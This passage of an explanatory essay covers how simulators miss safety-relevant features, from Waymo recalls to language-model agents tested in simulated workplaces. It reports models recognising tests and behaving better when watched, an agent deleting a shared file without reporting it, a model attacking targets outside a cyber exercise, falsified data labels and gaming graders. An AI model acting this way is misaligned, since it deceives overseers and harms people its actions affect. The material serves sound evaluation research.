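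A second recall involved both failures to recognise a hazard and wrong priorities. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove into construction zones. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. To test for wrong priorities, a simulator needs closed lanes and other traffic at the same time, since testing each hazard separately would not force the software to choose between them.

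Waymo updated the software in June. In November it recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second recall over closed lanes suggests that the June update had not covered every case.

A safe response can also disappear when engineers change something else. Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, but the software treated them as blocking the bus, and they moved off while children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The software had always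 represented the bus and its lights, so a list of represented features would not have revealed the problem. Engineers would have had to repeat the school-bus tests after changing the predictions.

### How often do such failures happen?

Accident reports and recalls cover only things that went wrong, so they cannot show how dangerous driverless cars are overall. When NHTSA investigated Cruise, it examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision between a Cruise vehicle and a pedestrian, and three of those caused injuries. Calculating a crash rate would require the distance driven, which is not in NHTSA's summary. Even if the distance were known, the rate would be very uncertain with only five collisions, because the expected number over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7.

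Not every collision is evidence that the simulator lacked a feature. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume*. A careful human driver might also have hit the child. To decide whether the software was at fault, investigators need to know how early the child became visible and whether the car should already have slowed for the school.

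Incident counts that ignore exposure can also mislead about repairs. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The problem had therefore not gone away, but the update may still have reduced it. The faulty release had been widely deployed for about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since. Even if incidents per month had fallen by three-quarters, most would still have come after the fix.

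A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers needs the driverless fleet's crashes and mileage, and the human crash rate on similar roads. Waymo publishes such comparisons for its own cars and reports substantially fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower.

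A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still respond dangerously to a rare condition. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles and meets a deeply flooded fast road once every ten million miles. Even if every such encounter caused an injury crash, the overall rate would rise by only 10%.

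## Does the same problem arise when language-model agents are tested in simulated workplaces?

The same problem does arise, because a simulated workplace, like a driving simulator, can omit something that safety depends on. A language model is a neural network that produces text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out part of that text as commands, such as reading a file, sending an email or deleting a table. Developers test these agents in simulated workplaces before giving them access to real ones. The simulated workplace can also contain signs that it is a test, a problem that robot simulators mostly lack. A model that recognises these signs may behave better or worse than it would in a real workplace.

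### How another model writes the workplace

A language-model agent observes mostly text: its instructions, the contents of files, messages from users and the output of its commands. So a second language model can write the whole environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, does this with an open-source tool called Petri. A researcher describes a scenario, and an evaluator model acts it out. The evaluator writes the agent's standing instructions, defines its tools, plays the user and invents the result of every command, such as a plausible listing for a folder that doesn't exist. The evaluator can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, for example if the agent refuses the task or remarks that the task looks like a test.

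In these scenarios, the agent works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automatic grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms.

The terms used for robots also apply to language-model agents. The policy is the language model, and its actions are messages and commands. The state is everything true of the workplace, and the observation is the text the agent has received. The cost could be 1 whenever the agent does something harmful, such as spending money without permission. The safety-relevant features include whom an action affects, whether anybody can undo it, and what the user authorised.

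Telling an agent when to ask for approval can make it much safer, as tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (its September 2026 report on testing the new model) show. The tests used realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases without a policy on when to ask for approval, and in 8.0% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Users get the policy by default, so leaving it out of the test would have made the older model look more than twice as dangerous.

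### A database that looks unused

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space by cleaning up a database. One table, orders_2024, has an old name, but the billing program still reads it every night. The only visible sign of this is a line in the access log. If the simulated database has no access log, then

$$\varphi(\text{name},\ \text{size},\ \text{access log})=(\text{name},\ \text{size}),$$

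and φ merges this table with one that nobody has opened for a year. If the simulation also has no billing program, an agent that deletes every table with an old name passes the test. Suppose that in the real company one such table in twenty is still in use, and that the agent deletes ten of them per request. The probability that it deletes at least one live table is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The ancestor rule would fix only part of this omission. It would keep the fact of whether somebody still uses the table, because the harm from a deletion depends on it. But it would drop the log, which results from use and doesn't itself cause harm. A simulator with live tables and no log would penalise the agent for harm it could not have foreseen, and the only safe policy would be to ask before every deletion, just as the robot that cannot observe wetness has to brake early on every floor. If an agent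 doesn't observe the full state, its simulator needs to include the signs of danger as well as the causes.

When a language model writes the environment, the log may be present but wrong. Suppose a careful agent asks which programs are connected to the database. If the scenario description doesn't mention any, the evaluator may well invent a reply that lists none. The careful agent then deletes the table, as a careless agent would have done without asking, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

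*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar case from tests by the safety firm Gray Swan. An agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The test could expose this mistake because its designers had included the other team in the simulation.

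### Simulated users are too helpful

The user is also part of the environment, and a language model usually plays that role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such simulated users match people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from an airline's or a shop's customers under company rules. The study replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who received the same instructions and talked to the same agent. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks.

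They then scored 31 simulated users on a scale from 0 to 100. The score averages six components. Four describe behaviour: how the users write, how they share information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rates and the users' ratings of the agent match those obtained with people. For a single behaviour, such as expressing frustration, the score compares two frequencies:

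$$\text{match}=100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

where M is the frequency among simulated users and H the frequency among people. If people expressed frustration in 10% of messages and simulated users in 5%, the match would be about 67.

People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. The gap was wider for writing style, where the simulated user scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users scored between 46.9 and 67.2, worse than the best general-purpose models. Simulated users tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

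This could hide a danger in the database case, because a simulated user may mention at the start that the billing program needs orders_2024, while a real user may not think of it until the invoices fail. But Zhou and colleagues measured success and satisfaction, so their results don't show how much simulated users affect safety. Their participants were also paid to play customers and had none of their own money at stake, so real customers may be even harder to imitate.

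### What if the simulator contains signs that the world lacks?

Let x be everything the simulated and real workplaces have in common, and let z indicate a sign of testing, such as an implausibly convenient tool or an obviously fake file. The value of z is 1 in the simulator and 0 in the real workplace. A test designer who hopes the results will carry over is assuming that z is irrelevant, or φ(x, z) = x.

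The transfer theorem covers only policies that choose their actions from φ. A model that recognises the test also uses z, so its actions come from

$$\pi(a\mid x,\ z=1)\ \text{ in the test and }\ \pi(a\mid x,\ z=0)\ \text{ at work}.$$

These are in effect two policies, and the test measures only the one the agent doesn't use at work. It might ask permission before every deletion when z is 1 and never when z is 0. Making x more accurate doesn't help if the agent can still recognise the test from z. A language model that behaves well only in tests resembles the robot that runs into people only in corridors with green walls. But it is much easier to imagine how training could produce such a model, since developers correct the misbehaviour they find in tests.

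In practice, a model may miss some tests and mistake some real work for a test. Let q be the probability that it believes it is in a test when it is, and r the probability that it believes so at work. If it misbehaves at rate c₁ when it believes it is in a test and at rate c₀ otherwise, then

$$\text{test rate}=q\,c_1+(1-q)\,c_0,\qquad \text{real rate}=r\,c_1+(1-r)\,c_0 .$$

The two rates are equal if q = r, whatever c₁ and c₀ are. A test can therefore represent real behaviour even if the model suspects it is being tested, provided it has that suspicion equally often at work. Souly and colleagues make a similar point by distinguishing suspicion that the environment is fake from suspicion that only a tester would assign the task. If people assign the same tasks in real use, the second kind of suspicion arises there too, and the test remains representative. But many dangerous tasks are not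 yet given to models at work, and for those a realistic environment may not be enough to make the test representative.

### How often models recognise tests

Most ordinary tests are very easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for "metagaming" (reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor it).

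| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The classifier recognised tests largely from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

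At least 98.9% of the ordinary tests in the study were recognised as tests. With q = 0.989 and r = 0.0538, a model that misbehaved only when it didn't suspect a test would misbehave about 86 times as often at work as in the tests. This is close to a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested during the task, or may not act on its suspicion.

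A model can also recognise tests without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI results for two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet it spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the spontaneous remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. At the best layer of each model, a randomly chosen test prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen real prompt more than 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

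### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. The best evidence comes from experiments that change this awareness directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one in which adding or removing test-related reasoning in a model's chain of thought changed its rate of covert actions. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes another in which researchers suppressed the awareness inside a model. The model then mentioned being tested in between 0% and 40% of runs, down from about 80%, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Interfering with a model's internals may also affect it in other ways, so reduced awareness may not explain the whole increase.

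Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. For GPT-6 Astra's system card, UK AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network.

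That would be reassuring only if the model never mistook the real world for a simulation. UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their task. In the formula, such a model has a c₁ higher than c₀, and any real situation it mistakes for a test becomes dangerous. UK AISI had not yet established how much the belief that its environment was simulated influenced GPT-6 Astra.

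Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, faced the opposite difficulty with the same model, whose results looked good. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But GPT-6 Astra also much more often mentioned being tested, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". That conclusion is right for one environment that the model recognises, although the large difference in rates shows that the two models behave differently in tests.

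The trend continued with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026. According to the highlights reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore indicate a decline. The scores are weaker evidence of safety than before, since more of the good behaviour may now depend on recognising the test, but they don't show that the newer model behaves worse at work.

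### Copying the real workplace

Souly and colleagues tried to remove signs that the agent was being tested. They had noticed that Petri's evaluator sometimes gave the agent suspiciously convenient tools or wrote obviously fake results. They therefore recorded the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends during real work, and copied its tools, instructions and way of managing long conversations.

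To test the copy, the researchers took real programming sessions from their own institute, summarised the task in each, and had the evaluator simulate it. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A score well below 50% would mean that the models noticed a difference but misread it, so it would not show that the transcripts were indistinguishable. All the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated ones that it had produced itself, a difference that was hard to avoid.

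The improved environment was less convincing when the task itself was unusual, and every model still judged the sabotage scenarios to be more test-like than real sessions. Across all scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of runs without a chain of thought and 36.3% with one. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, so the absence of sabotage in these runs doesn't rule out that behavior.

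Williams and colleagues went further and started from the real workplace itself. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent, and let a new model produce the final response again. The new model couldn't act on the live systems, since it might have caused the very harm that the test was meant to predict. Another language model therefore simulated the results of its commands, with four aids:

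- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands
- a collection of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge then saw one real session and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the cleanup task, read-only access to the real database would be especially useful, because an agent that asked about connections could find out about the billing program even if nobody had thought to include it in a scenario.

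A high realism score alone would not guarantee this. A made-up reply that lists no connections looks as realistic as a true one that lists the billing program, so the judge might pass a simulation that left out the one line that safety depended on.

OpenAI used the same method on 54,218 Codex tasks before it released GPT-6 Astra. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of the new model's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 42.6% of comparisons. But GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions.

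OpenAI gives that gap less weight than the judge's score, because several models had produced the original sessions and some may mention tests less often. It also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated sessions. The objection about different models is reasonable, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose own reasoning showed awareness of testing in only 2.8% of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra may notice signs that this judge misses. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the improvement doesn't depend on the model's stated awareness of being tested.

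### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct test of a simulated workplace is to use it to predict how often a model will misbehave, then count how often it does in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, using about 1.3 million from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They took conversations with the previous model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and later in real use.

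This comes close to the simulator that the transfer theorem requires, because the situations are a sample of real ones. They contain every feature that reached the previous model in text, whether or not anyone knew it was relevant to safety. They also contain few signs of testing, since the classifier labeled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those in real use. With these values of q and r, recognition of tests could hardly distort the measured rate.

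The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for earlier releases in retrospect. They compared the simulation's forecasts with forecasts from a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble in the past, which could predict only some of the categories. Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these and the difficult prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation did better mainly for the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed most, which are also the ones a developer most needs to know about.

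The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations in the simulated environment. A faithful environment would have reproduced the real rates, but most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the environment and not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test software generated replies slightly differently from the public product, and they have since removed that difference.

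Outsiders can use the method too, with less accuracy. The researchers repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time.

Replaying conversations is worst at catching rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including even one case. The replayed conversations also come from people using an older model with older tools. If the company gives its new agent permission to delete tables for the first time, no earlier conversation will contain a request to clean up the database.
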